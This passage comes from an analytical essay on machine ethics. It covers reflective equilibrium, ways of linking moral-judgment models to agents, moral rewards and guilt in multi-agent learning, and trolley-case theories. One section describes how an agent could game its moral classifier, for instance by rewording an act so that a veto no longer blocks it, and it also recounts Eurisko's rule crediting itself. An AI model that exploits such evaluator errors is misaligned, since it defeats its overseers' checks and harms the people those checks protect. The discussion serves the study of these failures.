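Critics have long raised this objection to reflective equilibrium itself. Knight discusses someone who starts out convinced that killing at random is a moral duty. Defenders reply that in wide reflective equilibrium this person would have to consider every relevant argument and theory, which is much more demanding than making his opinions consistent. Knight accepts that someone with sufficiently fixed views might still hold them at the end, and compares him to a scientist who follows the proper procedures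 but will not give up creationism.

According to the reply, refinement comes mainly from arguments and evidence outside the seed set. In the kidney example, the designers changed a consistent principle because they learned what it did to poorer patients. The case of the silent patient similarly improved GenEth's rule by drawing attention to something nobody had considered. The formal model has no step at which Nadia learns anything new. Its designers suggest that background theories could limit which principles she may adopt, but someone would have to add those theories before she started.

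Moral graph elicitation exposes participants to other people's values, and 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about them. But the process counts a change in values as wise when participants approve of it, and a majority can approve of a change for the worse. Rawls suggested looking for a factual mistake or a bias behind a rejected judgment, which offers a further test. If participants could say what someone with the old value had overlooked, researchers could check whether it was true.

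## How can a model of moral judgment guide what an agent does?

Even a carefully refined set of values affects what an agent does only once someone connects it to the agent's choices. Designers can use a model of moral judgment to veto acts, add a moral term to the agent's reward, or give the agent an internal state that works like a moral sentiment.

Suppose a courier robot's lamp fails at dusk. The robot can take the lamp from a parked bicycle and deliver its parcel on time, fetch a spare from the depot and arrive late, or give up. Its owner values these results at 10, 6 and 0 points. A judgment model estimates the chance that people would call each option wrong.

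| Option | Points | Chance of "wrong" | Veto above 0.5 | Penalty of 3 × chance | Penalty of 10 × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bicycle lamp | 10 | 0.9 | Blocked | 7.3 | 1 |
| Go to the depot | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Give up | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 | −4 |

The robot goes to the depot if it has the veto. If it has the moral term instead, it takes the lamp when the penalty multiplier is below 5 and goes to the depot when it is above 5. The designer therefore has to decide how heavily to weigh wrongs against late parcels, much as people weigh money against a stranger's pain.

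An internal state lets the robot's past actions affect its later choices. Suppose taking someone's property switches on a state that subtracts 2 points a minute until the robot returns the property. If the delivery takes four minutes, taking the lamp is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and a robot that can foresee this goes to the depot. If the delivery takes one minute, taking the lamp is worth 8, so the robot takes it. But the robot then has a reason to bring the lamp back, which it wouldn't have under either of the other methods.

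### A moral classifier in text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared vetoes and penalties in 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The player types commands such as "take lamp", and the game describes what happens. Students spent six months reading the games' source code, marking every morally significant event and rating its severity from 1 to 3 (theft is a 2, murder a 3). The games often reward harm. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

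The researchers used these ratings to measure harm. To steer the agent, they trained a separate classifier on everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, which is also one of Delphi's sources. The agent had learned a value for each command from the game's points. If the classifier's score for a command passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from that value, which was enough to rule out the command in nearly all cases. In another version, the agent lost 0.5 points of reward whenever it performed such a command. The researchers also tried both methods with the students' ratings, to see what a perfect classifier would achieve.

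| Method | Harm per episode | Percentage of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty, trained classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Near-veto, trained classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Penalty, perfect classifier | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Near-veto, perfect classifier | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The near-veto with the trained classifier reduced harm by 39% and hardly affected the score. The paper's text gives 64%, but its averages do not support that figure. Two games account for about half of the reduction, and harm rose in three others.

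An agent learns from a penalty only after it has done something wrong, whereas the near-veto reduced harm from the start of training. But a penalty can depend on an act's consequences. The near-veto relied on a classifier whose only input was a sentence such as "I take lamp", which doesn't indicate whose lamp it is.

When the program subtracted an amount proportional to the classifier's score instead of applying a hard threshold, harm rose to 2.42 and the agent earned only 3.08% of the points. A classifier trained to judge how pleasant situations are did worse overall than the moral classifier, with harm of 2.44, but allowed fewer of the most serious harms.

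These agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so the experiment provides little evidence about the trade-off between harm and score later in a game. The expert walkthroughs earned every point and took few unnecessary immoral actions, but they still caused 14.12 units of harm. Some harm therefore seems necessary to finish these games, and an agent whose veto blocked every harmful action would probably get stuck.

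### Moral rewards for learning agents

Other researchers write the moral term as a formula instead of modeling anyone's judgments. They usually test it in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so a selfish learner defects.

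In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave pairs of simple learning agents different moral rewards in three repeated games. Some rewards depended on consequences, others on following a norm or showing a virtue. The researchers then applied the approach to a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024).

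The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. Under this reward, cooperating always earns more than defecting: 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 against a defector. The deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The agent is not penalized for defecting against a partner who defected.

The language model learned moral strategies from these rewards, even after earlier training had taught it to play selfishly. Some of the strategies carried over to other games. But the model trained on the utilitarian reward also cooperated when this lowered the total payoff. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. The two always lead to the same choice in the training game, so the model could not learn the difference from the reward.

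*MoralReason* (2025) adds that the long training and the similarity of the test games make it hard to show that the model learned anything general. It also objects that such training rewards only the final choice, and proposes training the reasoning as well.

Designers can also train an agent without a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses economic utility functions to work out what a selfish player and a moral player would each do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trains GPT-4o to copy those choices. Designers still have to choose the utility functions.

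### Guilt and aversion to inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave learning agents a dislike of unequal rewards. In two games, five agents collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. Purely self-interested agents did badly in both games.

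The modified reward is

*U* = *r* − *α* × *behind* − *β* × *ahead*,

where *r* is the agent's own points. *Behind* is how far the agent trails each of the others, averaged over all of them, with 0 for anyone it does not trail. *Ahead* is the corresponding average for its lead. Hughes and colleagues call the first term a simple model of envy and the second a simple model of guilt.

The best results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. Suppose one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 2 each. The leader is 8 ahead of each of the others, so it loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and ends with 9.6. Each of the others trails the leader by 8 and is level with the other three, an average gap of 2, so it loses 5 × 2 = 10 and ends with −8. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the program compares running totals in which older apples count for less.

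A learning agent struggles to connect overpicking with the ruin of the orchard, which comes much later. The guilt term takes points from the agent as soon as it pulls ahead of the others. The envy term gives agents that have fallen behind a reason to fine the greedy ones, which the game allows, though the punisher also loses points.

Guilt increased cooperation in Cleanup if enough agents had it, but envy did not. In Harvest, envy helped a great deal even if only one agent in five had it, and guilt helped a little when all five did. But guilt in this model is a response to having more than others, so an agent that picks apples quickly and harms nobody loses as many points as one that got ahead by free-riding.

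Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, tie guilt to a particular act. In their model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a counter goes up by one each time an agent defects. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent gives up some of its payoff to lower it, and may also switch to cooperating. Some agents have an infinite threshold and never feel guilt. Others feel it after one defection. Of these, "non-social" agents feel guilt whatever their partner does, while "social" agents feel it only if their partner also feels guilt.

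Suppose two agents play ten rounds. When an agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. An agent also loses 1 point for guilt, but it can check its partner's guilt without losing points.

| Pairing | What happens | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Two social agents | Both defect once, pay for their guilt and cooperate for nine rounds | 8 and 8 |
| Social agent and guiltless defector | Both defect throughout | 0 and 0 |
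| Non-social agent and guiltless defector | The first defects once, pays for its guilt and cooperates for nine rounds, while the second keeps defecting | −10 and 18 |

Agents then tend to copy the strategies of high scorers. If everyone plays everyone, non-social guilt dies out because defectors exploit agents who feel it. Social guilt can spread if checking the partner lowers an agent's score only slightly, and it works best when the penalty from guilt is about as large as the loss from cooperating. If the penalty is much smaller, agents do better by accepting it and continuing to defect. If it is much larger, guiltless defectors take over.

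Guilt spreads under a wider range of costs when agents interact only with their neighbours, because cooperative agents form clusters. Even non-social guilt can survive under these conditions. The same work appeared in a journal in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*.

Social guilt depends on agents being able to tell whether their partners feel guilty. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that a chatbot can say sorry while giving up almost nothing, and that a badly designed AI might fake remorse and then offend again. She also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single set of simulations, because simulations rest on many assumptions.

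### Does the agent keep helping when it costs more?

Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, turn this idea into a test for artificial agents. They propose that one agent acts more morally than another if its moral behaviour declines less as costs rise, provided it still responds sensibly to costs in morally neutral tasks. The second condition rules out agents that ignore all costs.

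Their experiment has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat any of it. The short agent can pick only from shrubs, fails 70% of the time, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for the short one. The researchers put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red so that the tall agent has to give up eating time to cross it and help.

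Three tall agents were trained with a guilt term like the one Hughes and colleagues used, with *β* set at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and then tested on deserts of new sizes, including some wider than any in training. As the desert grew, the agent with the highest *β* consistently helped more than the middle one. The agent with the lowest *β* stopped helping once it required a sacrifice.

This tests only the first condition, so Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, since the most helpful agent may just have inflexible habits. They doubt that the tall agents would behave differently if the short agent disappeared.

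An agent could meet both conditions and still have a selfish motive. A nephew who hopes to inherit might drive through snow every week to visit his aunt, yet refuse to cross the road for a cheaper coffee. His help is selective and takes effort, but he does it for the money. A researcher could learn more by having the aunt change her will, but would first have to guess that the will mattered. Researchers can look up *β* in the fruit-picking agents' reward formula, but nobody wrote a corresponding number into a language model, so behavioural tests matter more for language models.

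Language-model agents often fail to meet even the first condition. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed them in repeated games where moral norms conflicted with self-interest. Many abandoned the moral behaviour, particularly when it would have left them worse off.

### Emotions an agent cannot change, or values it can

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) argues for moral emotions that an agent cannot modify, because an agent that can rewrite its own code could remove its guilt. He observes that people are prone to greed and addiction, and that guilt and shame usually restrain them because they cannot switch these feelings off. Clever reasoning cannot replace these emotions, since people also use it to excuse what they want to do. Waser wants well-designed emotions that can overrule an agent's calculations, including one that stops it from wanting to have no equals.

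His evidence comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One new rule soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not alter it.

Waser reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, does not think sealing off an agent's goals can work in the long term. Yudkowsky would instead give the agent one overriding goal of benevolence, so that it would not want to change its goals. Waser replies that this works only if nothing outside interferes and the goal never contradicts itself. His own proposal relies on emotions that nobody can modify, so nobody could correct one that the designers got wrong. The agent would then be like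 the woman at the trampoline park who still hesitates to push her friends into soft foam, except that experience could never change its reaction. The paper does not test the proposal on a working system.

Michele Campolo takes the opposite approach with what he calls free agents. The designer gives such an agent an initial way of scoring states of the world. The agent learns how the world works and how to reason, and its reasoning can then change how it scores those states. Campolo compares it to a philosopher who studies ethics, changes her mind about what is valuable and begins to act differently. He argues that an agent that only follows instructions relies on its designer's understanding of good and bad, and would preserve the designer's mistakes. He suggests that a free agent built 500 years ago might have objected to witch-hunts.

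He illustrates the mechanism with a robot that chooses clothes by fixed rules but also stores the belief that yellow is the most important colour. Another part of the program looks for conflicts between the robot's actions and its beliefs about value, and overwrites the rule when it finds one. The robot then starts to choose yellow shoes. In a free agent, learned reasoning would supply the beliefs.

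One critic replies that this only replaces the problem of finding a safe objective with the problem of finding a process that leads to one. Campolo agrees that one could describe the whole process as maximising a single fixed function, but thinks it is more useful to treat the values as changing.

Another critic doubts that the starting evaluation matters as little as Campolo seems to assume, because people who lack concern for others can learn a great deal about morality and use it to manipulate them. Campolo expects agents with different starting points to converge somewhat, but says he does not know how much and would run experiments to find out. A third objection is that the agent needs some idea of what counts as evidence about value. It needs a good model of people's intuitions if it treats them as evidence, and otherwise it is unclear how it could discover that it was wrong.

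### Exploiting the model's mistakes

Lenat's protected code stops an agent from altering the program that evaluates it, but the agent can still look for acts that this program misjudges. A mistake in a model of moral judgment is just a wrong prediction while the model only describes people, but once the model's output becomes a reward, the agent can increase that reward by finding acts the model rates too highly.

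If the courier robot's planning program describes the first option as "borrow the bicycle lamp", the judgment model lowers the chance of "wrong" from 0.9 to 0.4, and the veto no longer blocks the option. With the larger penalty, taking the lamp is worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the depot's 5. If the same model also controls the guilt state, that state never switches on. Delphi's mistake about genocide that creates jobs suggests how much a few added words can change a model's judgment.

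High average accuracy gives limited protection, because the agent does not choose acts at random. Suppose the model wrongly approves 1% of harmful acts, and its mistakes are independent. If the agent considers *n* harmful acts that would all benefit it, the chance that the model approves at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Profitable harmful acts considered | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
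| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An agent that becomes better at searching can therefore behave worse even if the judgment model stays the same. A test on ordinary cases would not reveal this, because it would still show 99% of harmful acts blocked.

In the text adventures, harm under the near-veto was 1.90 with the trained classifier and 0.13 with the perfect one, so the classifier's mistakes account for nearly all the remaining harm. The trained classifier was only 63.4% accurate on hard moral questions, and a newer model would probably do much better. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test whether their agents had learned to favour harmful commands that the classifier missed or had come across them by chance.

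Designers can ask people to judge the acts an agent chooses and retrain the model on the answers. This corrects the model's mistakes that the agent has already found, but the agent then searches for others. Requiring approval from a second model helps if the two make different mistakes. If each approves 1% of harmful acts and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one harmful act in 10,000. However, models trained on the same people's judgments are likely to share many mistakes.

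In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) describe agents that divide their confidence among several ethical theories. This can restrain the extreme behaviour that would result from following a single theory. Ecoffet and Lehman also report technical problems in combining the theories.

A designer can also limit the search, for instance by letting the courier robot choose only from options that people have already approved. The robot would then have fewer mistakes in the moral model to exploit, but it could not ask the cyclist to lend it the lamp unless people had already approved that request.

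## Where do modelled intuitions and ethical theories come apart?

An agent that learns from people's judgments can at best learn to do what people approve of, whereas an ethical theory is an account of what makes acts right whether or not people approve. The two match for most everyday acts, so a comparison has to look at cases where they differ, of which the trolley cases are the best studied.

### The theories on the trolley cases

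Like the program Jeremy, utilitarianism favours both pulling the lever and pushing the man, whereas people approve of the lever much more often.

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Pushing the man off the footbridge uses him this way, because his body stops the trolley, while the workman on the siding plays no part in the rescue. Kant's rule therefore fits the usual judgment that pushing the man is wrong but diverting the trolley is acceptable. His other well-known test, whether one could want everyone to act on the same principle, is less useful for distinguishing the cases, because "sacrifice one person to save five" describes both acts.

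In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) reduces this to a formula that picks the act under which the worst-off person fares best. In both trolley cases, somebody dies whatever the bystander does, so the formula gives a tie. If the bystander breaks the tie by counting lives, the result is to pull the lever in one case and push the man off the footbridge in the other.

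Utilitarianism and contractualism therefore need an extra principle to separate the lever case from the push case. The usual candidate is the doctrine of double effect, the principle in Mikhail's moral grammar that permits harm as a side effect of enough good but not as a means to it. Like Kant's rule, it fits these two cases, but both principles have difficulty with others.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) reports polls of students in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. The students judged the switch and footbridge cases and three variants. In Loop, the siding rejoins the main track before the five, but a large man on the siding will stop the trolley. In Wave, a bystander waves the five off the track, and a sixth person who sees the gesture steps onto the track and dies. In Beckon, the bystander beckons a large man onto the track so that his body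 stops the trolley. The last three columns show what each principle permits.

| Case | Students who approve | Fewest deaths | Double effect | No direct force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | About 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loop | About 80% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wave | 70–90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckon | 30–40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Footbridge | About 25% | Yes | No | No |

None of the three principles predicts the poll results in every case. Counting deaths gets Beckon and Footbridge wrong, the doctrine of double effect gets Loop wrong, and a ban on direct force gets Beckon wrong. The polls were informal, and Railton calls them only suggestive, but Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) also reports that most people approve of diverting the trolley in Loop.

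A philosopher could add an exception for Loop, but would then need a reason for it beyond its fit with people's intuitions. Keeping double effect without the exception also creates a problem, because whether the five may be rescued then depends on a stretch of track that the trolley never reaches. The doctrine forbids the rescue when that track is behind the large man. If workers removed it, Loop would become an ordinary switch case and the doctrine would permit the rescue.

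The doctrine is also hard to program. Two bystanders who pull the same lever may have different plans, so the program needs information about what each intends. It also needs a threshold for how much good justifies the harm, and the doctrine does not supply one.

### What does the ETHICS dataset test?

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of test questions built around ethical theories. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts and also supplied some of Delphi's training data.

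| Part | What the model must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | "X deserves Y because of Z" |
| Well-being | Which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved | Eating a sour apple or eating a laundry pod |
| Duties | Whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility is reasonable | Not walking a dog because it went out 30 minutes ago |
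| Virtues | Whether a character trait fits the person | Eric holds a lift door for a running man: is he friendly? |
| Commonsense morality | Whether an act is clearly wrong | "I broke into a building" |

Crowdworkers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote many of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. Many examples come in sets that differ by only a few words, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by relying on single words.

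A model that does well has therefore learned something about which details matter to people, but it may not have learned the theory behind each part. The well-being part, labelled utilitarianism, tests only whether the model can judge how pleasant an event is for one person. It doesn't require the model to add up several people's welfare, which is the step that leads utilitarians to push the man.

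Two models can rank harms identically and still make different choices when the number of people affected varies. Suppose one model scores a headache at −1 and a broken leg at −2, while another scores them at −1 and −20. Both rank the broken leg as worse, so both get full marks for the ranking. If the choice is between sparing three people a headache and sparing one person a broken leg, the first model's totals are −3 and −2, so it prevents the headaches. The second model's totals are −3 and −20, so it prevents the broken leg.

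The duties part of ETHICS has a similar limit. A Kantian, a utilitarian and someone with no theory at all could agree that a dog that has just been out can wait for its next walk. ETHICS leaves out cases on which annotators disagreed, so it also lacks many cases on which the theories disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues used ethical theories partly because these can help settle conflicts between commonsense intuitions, but a dataset without such conflicts cannot test whether they do.

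A better test of whether a model understands a theory would ask it to apply that theory, by name, to a disputed case and then change a fact that matters only to that theory. Removing the track behind the man in Loop, for example, should change the answer under double effect but not the utilitarian answer. A model that only predicted popular opinion would give the same answer throughout. The cases would have to be new to the model, as in the tests that May recommends.

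Each label in ETHICS records what some workers answered, so a model that predicts the labels has descriptive knowledge of those workers, even if its output contains the word "wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues, however, describe ETHICS as a test of knowledge about what should be, as opposed to what is.

### Do some intuitions respond to the wrong things?

Philosophers often treat a clash with intuition as a reason to reject a theory. H. J. McCloskey, for instance, described a sheriff who could frame one innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people. Utilitarianism seems to require the sheriff to frame the man, and McCloskey thought this a decisive objection.

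Singer replies that such intuitions may not deserve this authority. For most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed strong emotional reactions to such violence. Killing someone by throwing a railway switch has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time for a similar reaction to evolve. The different verdicts on throwing the switch and pushing someone would then reflect how long each way of killing has existed, which Singer considers morally unimportant. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the cases, and no point in looking for a principle to justify the verdicts.

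He also rejects the comparison between an ethical theory and a scientific one. A scientific theory has to explain observations, but an ethical theory answers the question of what we ought to do. It could contradict all our intuitions and still be better than a theory that matched them. If he is right, a program's accuracy in predicting people is no evidence for the moral principles inside it.

Singer relied partly on Greene's early findings about response times, which Greene later gave up. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, also puts less weight on evolution and attributes the aversion to pushing someone in the footbridge case mainly to learning. He does not think this makes the aversion trustworthy, because good intuitions require data that resemble the cases a learner will face and feedback that fits her values. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may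 be unprepared for ice fishing in Manitoba.

Intuitions about the footbridge case rest on unrepresentative data, because in ordinary life pushing a person off a bridge causes a death and saves nobody. Greene thinks intuitions about public controversies such as abortion tend to get unreliable feedback, because each group can reward its members for sharing its reactions. He therefore expects intuitions to work fairly well inside a group, where they discourage lying and stealing, and badly in disputes between groups. He thinks hard moral problems call for reasoning about consequences, which makes consequentialism more attractive.

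Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, presents Greene and Singer with a dilemma. If they dismiss the intuition against pushing one person to their death to save five because it is emotional or evolved, the inference is bad, since the intuition that five deaths are worse than one may have evolved too. If they dismiss it because it responds to something morally irrelevant, they need a moral judgment about what is relevant, and the brain scans add nothing to the argument.

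Singer concedes that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view without further argument. Psychology can still contribute by showing what people's intuitions respond to, which they often do not know. If an experiment showed that doctors favour whichever patient is listed first, the doctors would need little or no ethical theory to recognise the problem. The footbridge case is harder because people disagree about whether using someone's body to stop the trolley matters morally.

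### Railton's reply: intuition as a learned skill

Wave and Beckon challenge an earlier step in the debunking argument. In both cases, the bystander gestures from a distance, and people could make such gestures long before railways existed. Neither physical force nor the age of the method can explain why approval is at least 30 points higher for Wave than for Beckon.

Railton thinks people rely on a general understanding of other people that they build up from infancy. Children aged three and four already question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so they don't just absorb instructions. On this view, a student considering the footbridge dilemma is partly asking what kind of person would push the man.

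To check this, he asked students how they would feel about a roommate who had acted in each case. For Switch, Loop and Wave, most said their trust would not change. For Footbridge, 70% to 80% said their trust would fall, and the answers for Beckon were nearly the same. When asked to imagine facing the victim's family, students mostly expected to feel guilt in the first group of cases and shame in the second.

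Trust therefore fits all five cases, while no principle in the table does. But people may trust the roommate less because they already think the act was wrong. A more informative case would be one where people approved of an act but still trusted the person less for doing it.

A poll about self-driving cars gives some further support. Over several years, the share of students who approved of a car that would swerve to save five pedestrians, even if this killed its only passenger, rose from 35% to 65%. Railton suggests that students had stopped thinking of the car as a person with a character. Different students answered each year, so the rise may have other causes. If he is right, a machine that copied people's verdict on the footbridge would be copying a judgment about human character that may not apply to machines.

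Railton (2014) had already argued in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly. According to Greene's summary, Railton thinks people who condemn the siblings in Haidt's incest story may be right even if they cannot say why. On this view, the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though the story ends well.

Greene agrees that intuitions can be clever but doubts that this makes them moral. Railton describes a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, changes her style and wins. Greene imagines a prosecutor with even better instincts who plays on the jurors' prejudices and gets an innocent man convicted. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that philosophers who rely on the outputs of a learning process must give reasons to trust them, even if the process is sophisticated.

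### Selecting reliable intuitions for AI

If only some intuitions are reliable, designers could try to separate them from the rest. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose doing this by adding to the definition of a moral intuition the condition that the person feels substantially confident. This excludes guesses, and they cite evidence that confident judgments change less over time.

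Researchers would start by collecting intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might tell participants that a question is controversial, which reduces overconfidence, or present other ways an event could have turned out, which reduces hindsight bias. Next, researchers would look for reasons behind the intuitions and connect them with principles. Some disagreements would remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if the two intuitions favour different cooperative uses of AI, neither comes from bias or self-interest, and good reasons support both. Politicians and the public would settle these reasonable conflicts.

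Cecchini and colleagues give marketing algorithms as one example. Some people think consumers should be free to trade their data for benefits, with a right to opt out. Others want companies to obtain consent first. The researchers expect the United States to lean towards the first view and the European Union towards the second.

It is hard to decide what counts as a bias. Singer would remove the aversion to pushing someone off the footbridge, while Railton would regard it as a sign of skill, so researchers would have to take a side before filtering anything. Cecchini and colleagues admit that they assume some norms, such as respect for human dignity, and think this is unavoidable. Assuming such norms is reasonable for racial prejudice, which few people would defend openly, but it doesn't help decide whether the aversion to pushing is a bias.

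They also expect moral questions to bring out people's cooperative side, citing evidence that cultures everywhere approve of helping one's group and returning favours. Greene could accept the evidence and still object, because he thinks intuitions work worst between groups, and disputes over AI often set one group against another.

### Ethical theories as shortcuts

*Bounded Morality* explains the clash between theories by the limits on anyone's time and computing power. A moral reasoner has to decide how much of the world to represent, which Kanwal and colleagues call breadth, and how far ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth. In their formal model, breadth *b* is the number of people or groups the reasoner tells apart plus the number of links between them. Depth *H* is the number of steps it looks ahead. A simplified cost formula is

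cost = *αb* + *βbH*ᵖ,

where *α*, *β* and *p* are constants. If all three equal 1 and the budget is 60, a reasoner with a breadth of 5 can look 11 steps ahead, since 5 + 5 × 11 = 60. With a breadth of 20, it can look only 2 steps ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a social network that has two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or both the extremists and the connector. Higher scores mean less polarisation.

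| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Sanctions against the connector quickly stop extreme views from spreading, but they cause resentment that later reaches everyone. A moderator who looks two steps ahead chooses them and ends up about 0.32 worse off than necessary, a loss known in the model as moral regret. A moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as one group suffers the same loss, because sanctioning the extremists alone is no longer an option. Two moderators with the same goals can therefore disagree about whom to sanction.

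Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as strategies for reasoners with limited resources, though they call their descriptions of the theories caricatures. A utilitarian considers many people and simply adds up their welfare. A deontologist saves effort by ruling out some acts in advance. A contractualist examines a few people's objections in depth, and a virtue ethicist relies on trained habits without looking ahead at all.

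The model assumes a true welfare function, and regret is the shortfall from the best total that this function allows. Kanwal and colleagues say they do not argue for particular values, and they define progress as doing better by whatever objective one has fixed. But adding up welfare over time is already close to utilitarianism. If every life counts as 1, someone who refuses to push one man to his death to save five has a regret of 4, whereas a Kantian would say she did the right thing and has nothing to regret.

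More computing power would not always settle such disputes either. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian picks the first because its total is 21 rather than 12. The contractualist formula ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Both judgments use complete information, so limited resources cannot explain the disagreement. Kanwal and colleagues allow that people may also disagree about welfare itself, but their model cannot determine who is right. Resource-rational contractualism has the same structure, with an ideal bargain in place of total welfare.

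The paper recommends that AI systems expand their moral reasoning as their capacity grows, instead of copying human judgments. If the welfare function were wrong, a more capable system would only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. It is easy to make the same move with a descriptive model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80% of people would call it wrong for a landlord to open a tenant's post. This fact about people gives the landlord a moral reason to leave the post alone only together with a further premise.

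One such premise is that people are good judges of this kind of case. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. The level of agreement would be much the same either way, so a researcher cannot tell from the survey alone which is true. That would take separate evidence about the judges, such as whether they have experience of similar cases and whether they have been rewarded for a prejudice.

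Another possible premise is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if they may be mistaken. The model would then have to represent the views of the landlords and tenants affected, and asking them would usually be better than predicting their answers. There would still be limits to what their opinion could justify, since a majority vote would not entitle a landlord to open an unpopular tenant's letters.

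In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a purely data-driven model can be right only by luck. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, began repeating their abuse and went offline the same day. Talat and colleagues made a similar point about programs that learn from majorities. Olson proposes building in a few basic principles, such as the wrongness of harming others, and having the machine check new norms against them.

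He also proposes a test in which researchers train a system on ordinary moral examples, then on a second set with the verdicts reversed. The system should reverse its verdicts on conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but still classify hitting people with a bat as wrong. A system that learns only from labels would probably reverse both.

The test would detect a system that believes whatever it hears, but a system with a bad built-in principle would resist correction as firmly as one with a good principle. Olson takes seriously the related objection that built-in principles may rest only on the word of the people who wrote them. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook, but accepts that more work is needed.

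### Is a theory necessary?

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that good moral judgment needs general principles. They argue that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Players' enjoyment usually counts in favour of a game, for example, but a bully's enjoyment makes the bullying worse. A particularist would not be surprised that every principle in the trolley table fails in some case.

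W. D. Ross took a more moderate view, listing general duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, but giving no rule for ranking them when they conflict. Railton thinks this may be the theory closest to common sense in Western societies today. He adds that programs have learned to translate languages and recognise images without deriving their answers from a set of rules, and suggests that moral skill might work similarly.

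If particularists are right, a model can be a good judge without a theory. But a good judge notices what matters in each case, whereas a descriptive model predicts what the people sampled would say, and they may have missed something. Particularists can still correct such a mistake by pointing out the missed detail or comparing the case with a clearer one. In the landlord's case, someone might mention that the tenant is in hospital and had asked him to look out for a letter from her surgeon.
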